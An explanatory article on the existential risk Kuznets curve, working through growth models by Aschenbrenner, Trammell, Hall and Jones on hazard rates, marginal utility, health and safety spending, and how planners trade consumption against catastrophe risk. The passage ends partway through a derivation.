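# The existential risk Kuznets curve and whether AI developers' safety spending rises with their wealth

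## Kuznets curves, hazard rates and diminishing marginal utility

The existential risk Kuznets curve is a hypothesis from the economics of growth about societies whose technology has become powerful enough to destroy them. According to the hypothesis, the yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls as such a society grows richer, because people who already consume a great deal will give up a growing share of their output for protection. A graph of risk against wealth would therefore look like an upside-down U. The hypothesis depends on whether societies do spend a larger share of their output on safety as they grow richer, and one can ask the same about a company that grows rich by developing artificial intelligence.

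### From inequality to pollution to catastrophe

The Kuznets curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who asked in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955) whether incomes become more or less equal as a country develops. He proposed a "long swing" in which inequality widens while a country industrialises, holds steady for a time and then narrows.

Kuznets's figures mainly covered the narrowing of income inequality. In the United Kingdom the top 5 percent received 46 percent of income in 1880 and 24 percent in 1947. In the United States the same group's share fell from 31 percent in 1929 to 20 percent after the Second World War. He largely inferred the earlier widening, which he placed between about 1780 and 1850 in England, from the way industrialisation moved workers out of a countryside where incomes were low and fairly even and into cities where incomes were higher and more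 unequal. He described his paper as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation".

Kuznets also did not expect inequality to narrow by itself. Morgan and Souza (2025), in *Distribution in late development*, a study of Brazil, call the familiar curve a "crude interpretation" of the partial answer Kuznets gave. On their reading, his curve turns down only once laws and political decisions limit the concentration of wealth, and they note that later research on poorer countries has produced mixed results. This matters for everyone who has since borrowed the curve, because its shape alone does not show whether a decline was automatic or the result of deliberate decisions.

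Economists later drew the same inverted U for pollution against national income and called it the environmental Kuznets curve, but they explained it differently. Kuznets had reasoned about people moving between farms and cities. In the theory of the environmental curve, which the economist Nancy Stokey set out in 1998, people care less about additional goods and more about clean surroundings as they grow richer.

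Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied that reasoning to human survival in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019). In his growth model, consumption creates danger and spending on safety reduces it. Under moderate assumptions the risk follows an inverted U, which he suggested calling the "existential risk Kuznets curve". Aschenbrenner (2020), a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, kept the title and the result. He then rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell, an economist at the institute who had mentored the first draft. Two further versions share the title. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) derive the curve in a simpler setting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) present it as one of two indirect ways technological development can lower risk, along with bringing forward technical solutions to existing dangers.

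In the first draft, Aschenbrenner warned that the rise and fall in risk may take hundreds or even thousands of years, so the curve is hard to test against data. He also warned that it describes the choices of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for the whole society and bears all the costs and benefits. Real countries have no planner, and each can leave the cost of preventing a global catastrophe to the others. He therefore declined to present the curve as a forecast of what any particular country would do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk under advanced AI, restates the result with the same caveat, that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk.

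Aschenbrenner stated the result more firmly in *Securing posterity*, an essay for general readers in Works in Progress. He argued from the same model that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety, though he added that the model gives no definitive answer.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A war that permanently returned humanity to the Stone Age would count under the definition in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. A slow, irreversible spread of authoritarian rule would not count, because the model assigns zero value to everything after a catastrophe.

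The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that it ever happens. To get from one to the other, add up the hazard rate over all future years and call the total X. The probability of surviving for good is then e^(−X), and cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−X). (Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the words "cumulative risk" for X itself, which can exceed one and so is not a probability.)

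Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, a benchmark that Aschenbrenner takes from the economics of climate change. This is far higher than the natural existential risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of as below one in 870,000 a year. If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand. Any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run, because the hazard summed over time grows without limit.

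If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent and halves every 50 years, X adds up to only 0.072, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 93 percent. Three quarters of the danger falls in the first century. The starting level still matters a good deal. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and halves at the same pace, the chance of survival is about 49 percent.

A falling hazard is not always enough to avoid catastrophe, because it can fall too slowly. If the hazard takes 100 years to halve, then 200 years to halve again, then 400, with the time doubling at each step, it approaches zero but X still grows without limit. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, though it may take a very long time.

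People easily confuse the current hazard rate with the total risk over a century. In the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that announced the 2019 draft, one reader started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 19 percent for man-made existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The reader supposed that halting growth now would reduce this to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Someone pointed out in reply that Ord's figure is a total for the century, and that most of it comes from technologies he expects later on. They suggested that the present hazard might be more like 1 percent a century, mostly from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. If so, halting growth would remove only a small part of the present hazard.

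### Diminishing marginal utility and γ

An extra $1,000 adds more to the well-being of someone with an income of $20,000 than to that of someone with an income of $200,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Marginal utility is the well-being, or utility, that one more unit of consumption adds.

The elasticity of marginal utility, γ (gamma), is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. In the utility function that Aschenbrenner and Trammell use, an extra unit is worth c^(−γ) to a person who consumes c. Doubling a person's income therefore halves the value of extra money if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The table applies this formula to an extra $1,000, assuming that people consume their whole income and setting the value at an income of $20,000 to 100.

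| Income | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $40,000 | 71 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| $80,000 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |
| $200,000 | 32 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Every column falls, so extra money matters less to the rich whatever the value of γ. But giving up a given percentage of income for safety becomes easier as people grow richer only when γ exceeds one. If two people each give up 1 percent of their income for protection, the person on $20,000 loses $200 and the person on $200,000 loses $2,000. At γ = 1 the two sacrifices hurt equally, because the richer person gives up ten times as many dollars and each is worth a tenth as much to them. At γ = 1.5 the richer person's sacrifice hurts about a third as much as the poorer person's, and at γ = 0.5 it hurts about three times as much.

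There is fair evidence that γ exceeds one. Aschenbrenner points to research on asset prices and labour supply. He uses 1.5 in his simulations, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who describe it as a central estimate from macroeconomics. But this evidence comes from people at today's incomes, while the models run for centuries and assume the same γ holds in societies many times richer.

### Spending, share and risk

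Saying that richer societies "care more about safety" can mean that they spend more on it, spend a larger share of their output on it, or face less risk. Spending can rise without rising as a share of output, and that share can rise without risk falling.

An AI developer's safety spending can rise while its share of revenue falls. Suppose a developer's revenue grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while its safety budget grows from $50 million to $200 million. The budget has quadrupled, but its share of revenue has dropped from 5 percent to 2 percent. Economists would describe this with the wealth elasticity of safety spending, which is the percentage change in safety spending for each 1 percent change in wealth or revenue. The share rises only if that elasticity exceeds one. Claims about the share also need to specify the total, because a safety budget can shrink as a share of revenue and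 grow as a share of research spending in the same year.

Whether spending a larger share of output on safety lowers the risk depends on how dangerous the rest of the economy is becoming. In the 2019 model, the hazard rate rises by ε percent when total consumption rises 1 percent and falls by β percent when total safety output rises 1 percent. For illustration, Aschenbrenner sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, so a 1 percent rise in consumption increases risk somewhat more than a 1 percent rise in safety output reduces it. The next table applies his formula to an invented economy that spends 5 of its 100 units of output on safety and then doubles in size. The last row swaps the values of ε and β.

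| Safety spending after output doubles | Safety share of output | ε, β | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% (unchanged) | 0.4, 0.3 | up 7% |
| 12 | 6% (higher) | 0.4, 0.3 | up 1% |
| 14 | 7% (higher) | 0.4, 0.3 | down 4% |
| 9 | 4.5% (lower) | 0.3, 0.4 | down 3% |

Safety spending rises in all four rows. In the row with 12 units, its share of output also rises, but so does the hazard. This happens on the upward slope of the curve, where society is already moving resources into safety but too slowly to outweigh the growth in danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift of resources a "pivot to safety" and notes that a larger economy in Aschenbrenner's model can still have a greater annual risk. In the last row, the share and the hazard both fall. If safety measures are effective enough, a society can become safer while spending a smaller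 share of its output on them.

Aschenbrenner proves long-run versions of these cases. With a fixed safety share, the hazard rate falls towards zero if β is larger than ε and grows without limit if ε is larger. If β is larger than ε and γ is low enough, the planner lets the safety share shrink towards zero, and the hazard rate still falls towards zero.

The most uncomfortable case is when ε is moderately larger than β and γ is below one. Workers and scientists then move into safety until almost nobody is left producing for consumption, yet the hazard rate settles at a constant positive level, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Similarly, in the 2024 model, the safety share approaches 100% of output for every value of γ, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible only if γ exceeds one.

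As far as anyone can tell, the historical record resembles the row with 12 units. Aschenbrenner observes that efforts to reduce existential risk were close to nil a century or two ago. They have since grown through nuclear security, climate policy and AI safety research, so their share of output has probably risen. The risk has arguably risen too. He infers from this that ε is larger than β. He concedes that he found no good data on safety spending as his model defines it, so the inference rests on a general impression of both trends.

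## Why richer societies would spend a growing share on safety

The idea that richer societies will spend a growing share of their output on safety comes from research on health care. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007) asked why the share of resources Americans spent on health rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They argued that as people get richer, extra consumption loses value much faster than extra years of life do. A third car adds little to the life of someone who owns two, while an extra year of life lets that person enjoy everything they already have. Aschenbrenner built his model of existential risk on this reasoning.

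### What a year of life is worth

In Hall and Jones's simplest model, a person divides a fixed yearly income between consumption, c, and health care, h. Consumption gives the person utility u(c) each year, and health care determines how many years the person lives. Lifetime utility is the number of years multiplied by u(c).

Suppose the person moves one dollar a year from consumption to health. Every year of life becomes slightly worse, by u'(c), the marginal utility of consumption. In exchange the person lives a little longer, and each extra year brings utility of u(c). At the best division of income the loss and the gain are equal, which gives

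h / c = η × u(c) / (u'(c)c)

η (eta) is the percentage by which life gets longer when health spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. A year of life gives utility u(c). Dividing by u'(c) converts that utility into money, and dividing by c gives its ratio to a year's consumption. If η stays constant, the health share of income rises whenever this ratio rises.

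Economists can estimate the ratio from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 1,000 people each pay $2,000 to lower their risk by one in a thousand, together they pay $2 million to prevent one death on average. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, or about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6.

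How the ratio changes as people grow richer depends on γ, the elasticity of marginal utility. Hall and Jones use the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

or ū + log c when γ is exactly one. The constant ū matters because the model sets the utility of being dead to zero. When γ is above one, the second term is negative (at γ = 2 it equals −1/c), so without a positive constant everyone would be better off dead. In most of economics such a constant makes no difference, since people are only comparing one level of consumption with another. Here they are comparing consumption with time alive. Hall and Jones note that many earlier papers left the constant out and so confined themselves to values of γ between zero and one, where the health share has much less reason to rise.

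With this function the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption becomes

u(c) / (u'(c)c) = ū c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

and for logarithmic utility it is simply ū + log c. The table sets today's consumption to 1 and picks ū so that the ratio is 6 today in every row. The brackets show the health share of income if η is 0.03, an invented figure that puts today's share close to the American one in 2000.

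| γ | Today | Consumption doubles | Consumption quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 (15%) | 4.8 (13%) | 4 (11%) |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 (15%) | 6.7 (17%) | 7.4 (18%) |
| 1.5 | 6 (15%) | 9.3 (22%) | 14 (30%) |
| 2 | 6 (15%) | 13 (28%) | 27 (45%) |

At γ = 2 the constant is 7 and the ratio is 7c − 1, which is 13 at c = 2 and 27 at c = 4. Utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7 at any level of consumption. Living longer is the only large gain left, so the person spends heavily on it. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds only 0.7 to the ratio. At γ = 0.5, extra consumption remains so rewarding that the ratio and the health share both fall.

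For any γ below one, the ratio approaches 1/(1−γ) as consumption grows. That limit is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9, so in the second case the ratio would rise slowly from 6 and then level off. It rises without limit only if γ is one or more. The prediction of an ever-growing share therefore depends on γ, and people who agree about the value of life today can disagree about whether the share will triple or shrink.

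The formula also gives strange results for the very poor. At γ = 2, utility falls to zero at one seventh of today's American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level the formula implies that life is worse than death, although many people live on less and clearly want to go on living. Jones says in a later paper that this level is very low for plausible parameters and can be ignored. It isn't very low in this example, which is a reason to distrust the formula for people many times richer than today's Americans.

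### When medicine runs into diminishing returns

A rising value of life does not guarantee that the share of spending on health will rise, because additional health care can become less effective. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, further spending would be pointless no matter how much people valued life. Hall and Jones argue that the outcome depends on which falls faster, the value of extra consumption or the returns to medicine.

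To see which effect is stronger, they built a fuller model with 20 age groups and fitted it to American death rates and health spending from 1950 to 2000. They assumed that medical progress and higher spending together caused two thirds of the fall in death rates from causes other than accidents and homicides. Under that assumption, 1 percent more health input reduces the death rate by 0.25 to 0.40 percent among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04 percent among the oldest. The effect on length of life is smaller than the effect on death rates because most people whom medicine saves at 80 do not live many more years.

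Hall and Jones then calculated the health spending a planner would choose, using γ = 2 and a value of a statistical life of $3 million. In most of their simulations, the optimal share exceeds 30 percent of GDP by 2050. With γ only slightly above one, at 1.01, the optimal share instead declines gradually, because diminishing returns in medicine outweigh the slow rise in the value of life.

The model matches the actual share in 2000 fairly well, but only if the value of a statistical life is set near the bottom of the estimates at the time, as Hall and Jones did. Those estimates ran from about $2 million to $9 million. With $5 million, the model's best share for 2000 would have been 28 percent, almost double what Americans spent. The value of life largely determines the level of the share, and the curvature of utility determines how steeply it should rise.

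### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that the Journal of Political Economy published in 2016, carried the argument from health care to dangerous inventions. He began with what he called a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. Research usually succeeds and raises consumption by some percentage g. With a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. To a close approximation, research is worth the risk as long as

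g > π/(1−π) × u(c) / (u'(c)c)

The ratio on the right is the value of a period of life relative to consumption in that period. If it rises without limit as people grow richer, the inequality eventually no longer holds and research stops.

Suppose each round of research raises consumption by 2 percent and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Research remains worthwhile until the ratio reaches about 20. Starting from a ratio of 6, a society with γ = 2 stops once its consumption is about three times today's, and one with γ = 1.5 stops at roughly seven and a half times. With logarithmic utility, it stops only when consumption is around a million times today's, and with γ = 0.5 it never stops. If the chance of disaster were one in 200 instead, the limit would be about 4, and a society with a ratio of 6 should stop immediately whatever its γ.

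An early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) points out that the same mathematics fits two kinds of danger. A bad invention might kill everyone at once, as a nuclear war could. Or it might expose each person to a separate risk, as asbestos and lead paint did, so that a predictable fraction of the population dies each period while society carries on. With γ below one, growth continues in both cases. If the risks are separate, people live shorter lives than they could have. If the risk is extinction, they grow richer until the disaster, which is certain to happen eventually. With γ at one or above, society eventually gives up growth and survives, provided it has not already gone extinct.

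Each generation in the roulette model stops because its own lives have become too valuable to gamble, without any concern for later generations. The argument is therefore less demanding than most moral arguments for reducing existential risk, but it still assumes that the generation decides as one and that everyone who benefits from the research also bears the danger.

### Choosing between consumption and life-saving research

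The roulette model leaves out research that makes people safer, so Jones added a second version in which scientists can work on ideas for consumption goods or on ideas that save lives. Workers turn both kinds of idea into goods. The life-saving sector includes medicines, seatbelts, pollution scrubbers for coal plants and pool lifeguards. Jones gave the two sectors identical production functions so that any shift between them would come from people's preferences and from how well life-saving goods work.

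The death rate in this version is h^(−β), where h is the quantity of life-saving goods per person. β (beta) is the percentage by which the death rate falls when that quantity rises by 1 percent. Jones showed that a planner should divide workers according to

workers in life-saving / workers in consumption = β × death rate × value of life relative to yearly consumption

The value of life in this formula is the value of a person's whole remaining life. As society grows richer, the death rate falls, so there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but the value of life rises, so preventing each death is worth more.

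Suppose β is 0.25 and both consumption and life-saving goods per person double. The death rate falls by 16 percent. In a rich society with γ = 2, the value of life relative to consumption roughly doubles, so the product of the death rate and this relative value rises by about two thirds, and workers should move into life-saving. With γ = 1.2, the relative value of life rises by only 15 percent, so the product falls by about 3 percent and workers should move out of life-saving.

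In general, if γ is greater than 1 + β, research and labour shift into life-saving, and the share working on consumption shrinks towards zero. If γ is less than 1 + β, the life-saving share shrinks towards zero, even when γ is above one and each life is growing more valuable relative to consumption. The two shares settle at stable levels only if γ equals 1 + β. As in Aschenbrenner's model, very effective safety measures make a shift to safety less likely, because a little spending already removes most of the danger.

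Jones estimated β from American data. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year, a ratio of 0.29. He regards this as probably too high because it attributes the whole decline to health spending, including any part due to less smoking or better education. Hall and Jones's estimates for people aged 20 to 80 range from 0.10 to 0.25. On these figures, research should shift to safety if γ exceeds about 1.3. A γ of 1.5 meets this condition. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) does not, although it is enough to end growth in the roulette model.

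The two versions also differ in how much growth society gives up. In the roulette model, each new idea is dangerous, so society can remove the risk only by ending research. In the two-sector version, the death rate depends on how many life-saving goods people have, and consumption can keep growing, but more slowly than is feasible. Across the parameter values Jones considered plausible, long-run consumption growth ranges from 33 to 79 percent of its feasible rate, with an average of 56 percent. Long-run GDP growth does not slow, because GDP also includes life-saving goods.

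Consumption causes no deaths in the two-sector version, so nothing makes the death rate rise first and fall later. Aschenbrenner's later model adds a link between consumption and danger.

### Health spending as evidence

Most of the evidence on whether the share spent on safety rises with income comes from health care, which is largely a private good. The person who pays for a heart operation, directly or through insurance, is usually the person who lives longer because of it.

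Hall and Jones found that health's share of American consumption plus government purchases tripled between 1950 and 2000. That total grew by 2.31 percent a year per person, which implies that health spending per person grew by about 4.5 percent a year. If income alone drove the increase, the wealth elasticity of health spending would be about 1.9. Jones found that health's share of GDP also rose between 1971 and 2010 in all 16 wealthy countries that reported figures for both years.

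The increase has slowed since. Health's share of GDP in 2023 was similar to its level before the pandemic, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The official accounts put the share at 18.0 percent for 2024, up from 17.7 percent the year before (Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*). *Health Care Expenditure Expected to Top GDP Growth 2024 to 2033* reports a projection of 20.3 percent by 2033. To get from there to Hall and Jones's 30 percent by 2050, the share would have to rise about twice as fast each year as in the projection. Hall and Jones were calculating what a planner should spend, so a shortfall would not by itself refute them.

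A more serious difficulty is that rising income may not be what pushed the share up. Hall and Jones acknowledge that within the United States, people's health spending rises much less than proportionally with their income. They reply that insurance hides the effect, since patients with the same plan get similar care whatever they earn. Jones also discusses a study by Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo that used movements in oil prices to isolate changes in local income across counties in the southern United States. In that study, hospital spending rose by 0.7 percent when income rose by 1 percent, a rate at which the share would fall as people grow richer. Jones objects that people might reasonably have saved the money because these income changes were temporary, and that the changes might not have altered the insurance plans on offer because they were local.

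Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the argument depending mostly on the national trend. Many economists attribute that trend to new and expensive medical technology. Hall and Jones answer that people chose to invent and use the technology because they valued longer lives more. They also point out that the share rose in countries with very different health systems, which weakens the case for blaming American insurance. This does less to separate the effect of income from that of technology, since rich countries were all gaining access to the same new drugs and machines while their incomes grew.

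Research has also shifted toward health. Health accounted for about 7 percent of American research and development spending in 1960 and about 25 percent in 2007, according to figures Jones pieced together from several surveys. Across eight large wealthy economies, the share rose from about 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs made up around 4 percent of American patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999. Jones does not present this as a test of his model. Health spending is an imperfect measure of safety spending because it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads, and health research may be following health spending that grew for other reasons.

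Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, adds two examples from outside medicine, the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental regulations, and the growth of research on alternative energy. These are closer to catastrophe prevention than knee replacements are, because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay. Clancy calls the evidence correlational. Compliance costs can also rise because rules are badly designed, so a higher cost does not necessarily mean more safety.

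### How the value of life and γ vary in practice

A more direct test is how much more people pay to avoid death as they grow richer. In Hall and Jones's formula, the value of a year of life rises by slightly more than γ percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. γ would therefore be near 2 if studies found that the value of a statistical life rises twice as fast as income, and probably below 1 if it rises more slowly than income.

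Studies disagree about how fast the value of life rises with income. Jones cites a meta-analysis by W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, which found that it rises more slowly than income. He also cites two studies that followed the value of life over time, one by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn covering 1940 to 1980 and one by James Hammitt, Jin-Tan Liu and Jin-Long Liu. Both found that it rose about twice as fast as income.

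Jones asks what happens as a society grows richer over decades, so the studies over time fit his question better. But attitudes to danger and knowledge about it also change over decades, and in a study over time the effects of those changes can look like an effect of income. Comparisons between separate studies avoid some of this problem but mix different methods and populations. The disagreement matters because, taken at face value, the meta-analysis implies that the share spent on safety shrinks as income rises, while the studies over time imply that it grows.

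Economists also estimate γ from choices that don't involve a risk of death. If γ is high, an extra dollar is worth little in a year when consumption is already high, so people dislike large swings in consumption and demand a high return for holding risky shares. Hall and Jones consider 2 a reasonable value, based on research on asset prices, labour supply and saving. Jones reports that values above 1.5 are common in work on asset prices and labour supply.

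The evidence from saving is more mixed. When interest rates rise, people can consume less now and more later. In the standard model, 1/γ measures their willingness to do so, so a strong response means a low γ. Many studies, including an influential one by Hall, find a weak response, which implies a γ well above one. But Jones cites two studies that found a response strong enough to put γ below one, one by Annette Vissing-Jorgensen and Orazio Attanasio and the other by Jonathan Gruber.

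A γ above one seems more likely than not, and a γ above 1.3 is somewhat less certain. All of these estimates describe individuals' decisions about their own savings, jobs and safety. Using them to predict how much a society will spend to avoid extinction assumes that one utility function governs all these choices and that societies act on it.

### Pollution and global public goods

Pollution is a better comparison for that last assumption, because cleaner air is a public good, meaning that one person's payment for it benefits all their neighbours. The theory of the environmental Kuznets curve depends on γ too. In Stokey's model and a later one by William Brock and Scott Taylor, as Jones summarises them, a rich society gives up some growth for a cleaner environment when γ exceeds one. Aschenbrenner notes the important difference that pollution in Stokey's model makes life worse, while an existential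 catastrophe ends it.

Data on some pollutants fit the theory. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared urban air and river quality across countries in *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995). Most measures worsened and then improved as countries grew richer, usually starting to improve before income per person reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars. Smoke and dirty rivers are mainly local problems, so most of the people who benefit from a clean-up live under the government that pays for it.

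In a 1992 study for the World Bank, Nemat Shafik and Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay found that two other pollutants, carbon dioxide emissions and municipal waste per person, kept rising with income. Several rich countries have since cut their carbon dioxide emissions, which suggests that these emissions can fall at high incomes, but the cuts came late and after decades of international negotiation.

The whole curve also faces a statistical objection. Income and pollution both change steadily over time, and two such series can appear related even when neither affects the other. The economist David Stern argued in 2004 that many studies had ignored this problem and that the curve's statistical foundation was very weak. The choice of countries also affects the result. Stern and Michael Common found in 2001 that sulphur emissions per person followed an inverted U in a sample of rich countries but rose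 with income throughout in a global sample. A curve fitted to countries that have already cleaned up may therefore not apply to others.

Of these pollutants, carbon dioxide is the most like existential risk, because reducing either one is a global public good. A country with 5 percent of the world's people that pays the full cost of a measure against a global catastrophe receives only about 5 percent of the benefit. The rest goes to people elsewhere, whether or not they contribute.

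In Jones's model, the death rate depends on life-saving goods per person, so a population twice as large needs twice as many of them to stay equally safe. Aschenbrenner argues that existential risk depends on total spending, since one measure that prevents an engineered pandemic protects everybody at once. This makes safety more attractive to a planner, who would count all of those lives, but each country has reason to count only its own, however high γ is.

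## How the inverted U arises

Even a planner who counts every life has to decide when to start spending on safety and how much to spend. In the 2024 model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reduce this to one decision, the fraction of output that people consume, and the inverted U follows in a few lines of algebra. The model behind Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper is more detailed and shows how much the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

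### The simplest version

Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume. The planner chooses x, the fraction of A that people actually consume, so consumption is C = Ax. Society gives up the remainder for safety. It might spend the money on watching for new diseases, or it might forgo the income by banning a dangerous production process. Technology grows at a constant rate whatever the planner does. The hazard rate, δ, is

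δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. When technology advances by 1 percent and x stays the same, the hazard rises by α percent. When x rises by 1 percent, the hazard rises by β percent. (This β differs from the one in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, which measures how much safety output reduces the hazard.)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so new technology always adds danger unless policy changes. This is a large concession to pessimists about technology. They also assume that β is greater than one, which means safety measures have diminishing returns.

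Their third assumption, that β is greater than α, matters most. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption constant, x halves and all the new capacity goes to safety. The hazard is then multiplied by 2^(α−β), so it halves if α = 1 and β = 2 but rises by 41 percent if α = 2 and β = 1.5. When α exceeds β, people could stop the hazard from rising only by consuming less and less, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as destroying civilisation by other means.

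### When the planner starts to pay

Suppose the planner thinks about raising x by 1 percent. People would consume 1 percent more. Since an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), the gain is proportional to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). The hazard would rise by β percent, and a catastrophe would destroy v, the expected value of the whole future, discounted to the present. The loss is therefore proportional to β × δ × v. At the best choice of x, the gain and the loss are equal:

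C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

In a poor society with little dangerous technology, the left side is larger even when people consume everything, so the planner leaves x at 1. The hazard then rises by α percent for every 1 percent that technology advances. As technology improves, the right side grows, because there is more danger and a better future to lose. If γ is above one, the left side also shrinks. At some level of technology the two sides become equal, and from then on the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep them equal.

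Dividing both sides by βv gives the hazard rate from that point on:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv)

If v stays constant, the hazard depends only on how much people consume. At γ = 2, the hazard is inversely proportional to consumption, so people who consume twice as much choose to face half the risk.

Treating v, the value of the future, as constant is reasonable when γ is above one, because utility then has a ceiling, and so v does too. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, v is already at roughly 70 percent of its ceiling when the planner starts spending on safety. Any later increase in v makes the hazard fall faster, because the planner has more to protect.

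To express everything in terms of technology, replace C with Ax and δ with its formula. With v constant,

- x changes as A to the power −(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1)
- C changes as A to the power (β−α)/(β+γ−1)
- δ changes as A to the power (γ−1)(α−β)/(β+γ−1)

Given that β exceeds α, the hazard falls as technology advances only if γ exceeds one.

With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, the three powers are −2/3, 1/3 and −1/3. If technology rises eightfold, x falls to a quarter, consumption doubles and the hazard halves. The original formula gives the same hazard, 8 × (1/4)² = 1/2. The table sets technology, consumption and the hazard to 1 at the point where the planner starts spending on safety, and holds v constant after that.

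| Technology | Fraction consumed | Consumption | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 100% | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 1/2 |
| 64 | 6% | 4 | 1/4 |

The hazard falls more slowly than it rises. It rises from 1/8 to 1 while technology grows eightfold, but technology must then grow 512-fold before the hazard is back at 1/8. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard takes about a century to rise and about three centuries to fall back. People get richer the whole time. In the last row of the table, they give up 94 percent of what they could consume, yet they still consume four times as much as when the hazard peaked.

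In the model, the hazard rises only while society sacrifices nothing for safety and starts to fall with the first sacrifice, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit is unappealing. In reality, people already spend something on safety. Toby Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of safety spending in their sense, because it leaves out income lost to regulation and measures taken mainly against smaller disasters. A different hazard formula would remove the problem. If the first dollars of safety spending were extremely effective, the planner would start spending early, and safety spending and the hazard could rise together for a while. This would change the shape of the curve around its peak but not its long decline.

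### How fast the hazard must fall

Civilisation has a chance of lasting only if the hazard summed over all future years is finite. That sum is finite when γ is above one and technology grows by a constant percentage each year, because the hazard eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year too.

At γ = 1 the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. With α = 1, β = 2, and both the discount rate and technological growth at 2 percent a year, the hazard approaches 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. After a thousand years it would be about 0.1 percent a year. Each time t doubles, the chance of having survived halves.

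At γ = 0.5, with the other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, so civilisation lasts about 200 years on average. The value of the future and the value of consuming 1 percent more now grow at the same pace, so getting richer gives the planner no new reason to cut the hazard further.

Slowing technology can also spoil the sum. Suppose technology grows as t^k, so that its yearly percentage growth dwindles over time. With γ above one, survival is possible only if

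k > (β+γ−1) / ((β−α)(γ−1))

In the example with γ = 2, k must exceed 3, so technology has to grow more than eightfold each time the elapsed time doubles. With γ = 1.5, k must exceed 5, and technology has to grow more than 32-fold.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case of γ = 1.5, with α = 1, β = 2, and a discount rate and technological growth rate of 2 percent each. Their year zero is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In year 75, which is 2024, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. It peaks around year 100 at a little under 0.2 percent, and in the long run it halves roughly every 170 years. From year 75 onward, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65 percent.

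Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ̄ partly so that the hazard would start to fall around year 100, so the date of the peak is not a finding. The 65 percent figure depends on the same choices. The simulation shows that a society with ordinary preferences could pass through a dangerous period and reach safety, but it provides little evidence about how likely that is for us.

### Scientists, workers and scale

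In the simple version, technology improves on its own and the planner decides only how much of it to use for consumption. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, which underlies the 2020 paper, instead models where new technology comes from. People are either scientists or workers. Some scientists develop ideas for consumption goods and others for safety, and workers turn both kinds of idea into products. As before, ε measures how strongly total consumption raises the hazard, and β how strongly total safety output lowers it.

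The planner divides workers according to

workers in safety / workers in consumption = βδṽ / (1 − εδṽ)

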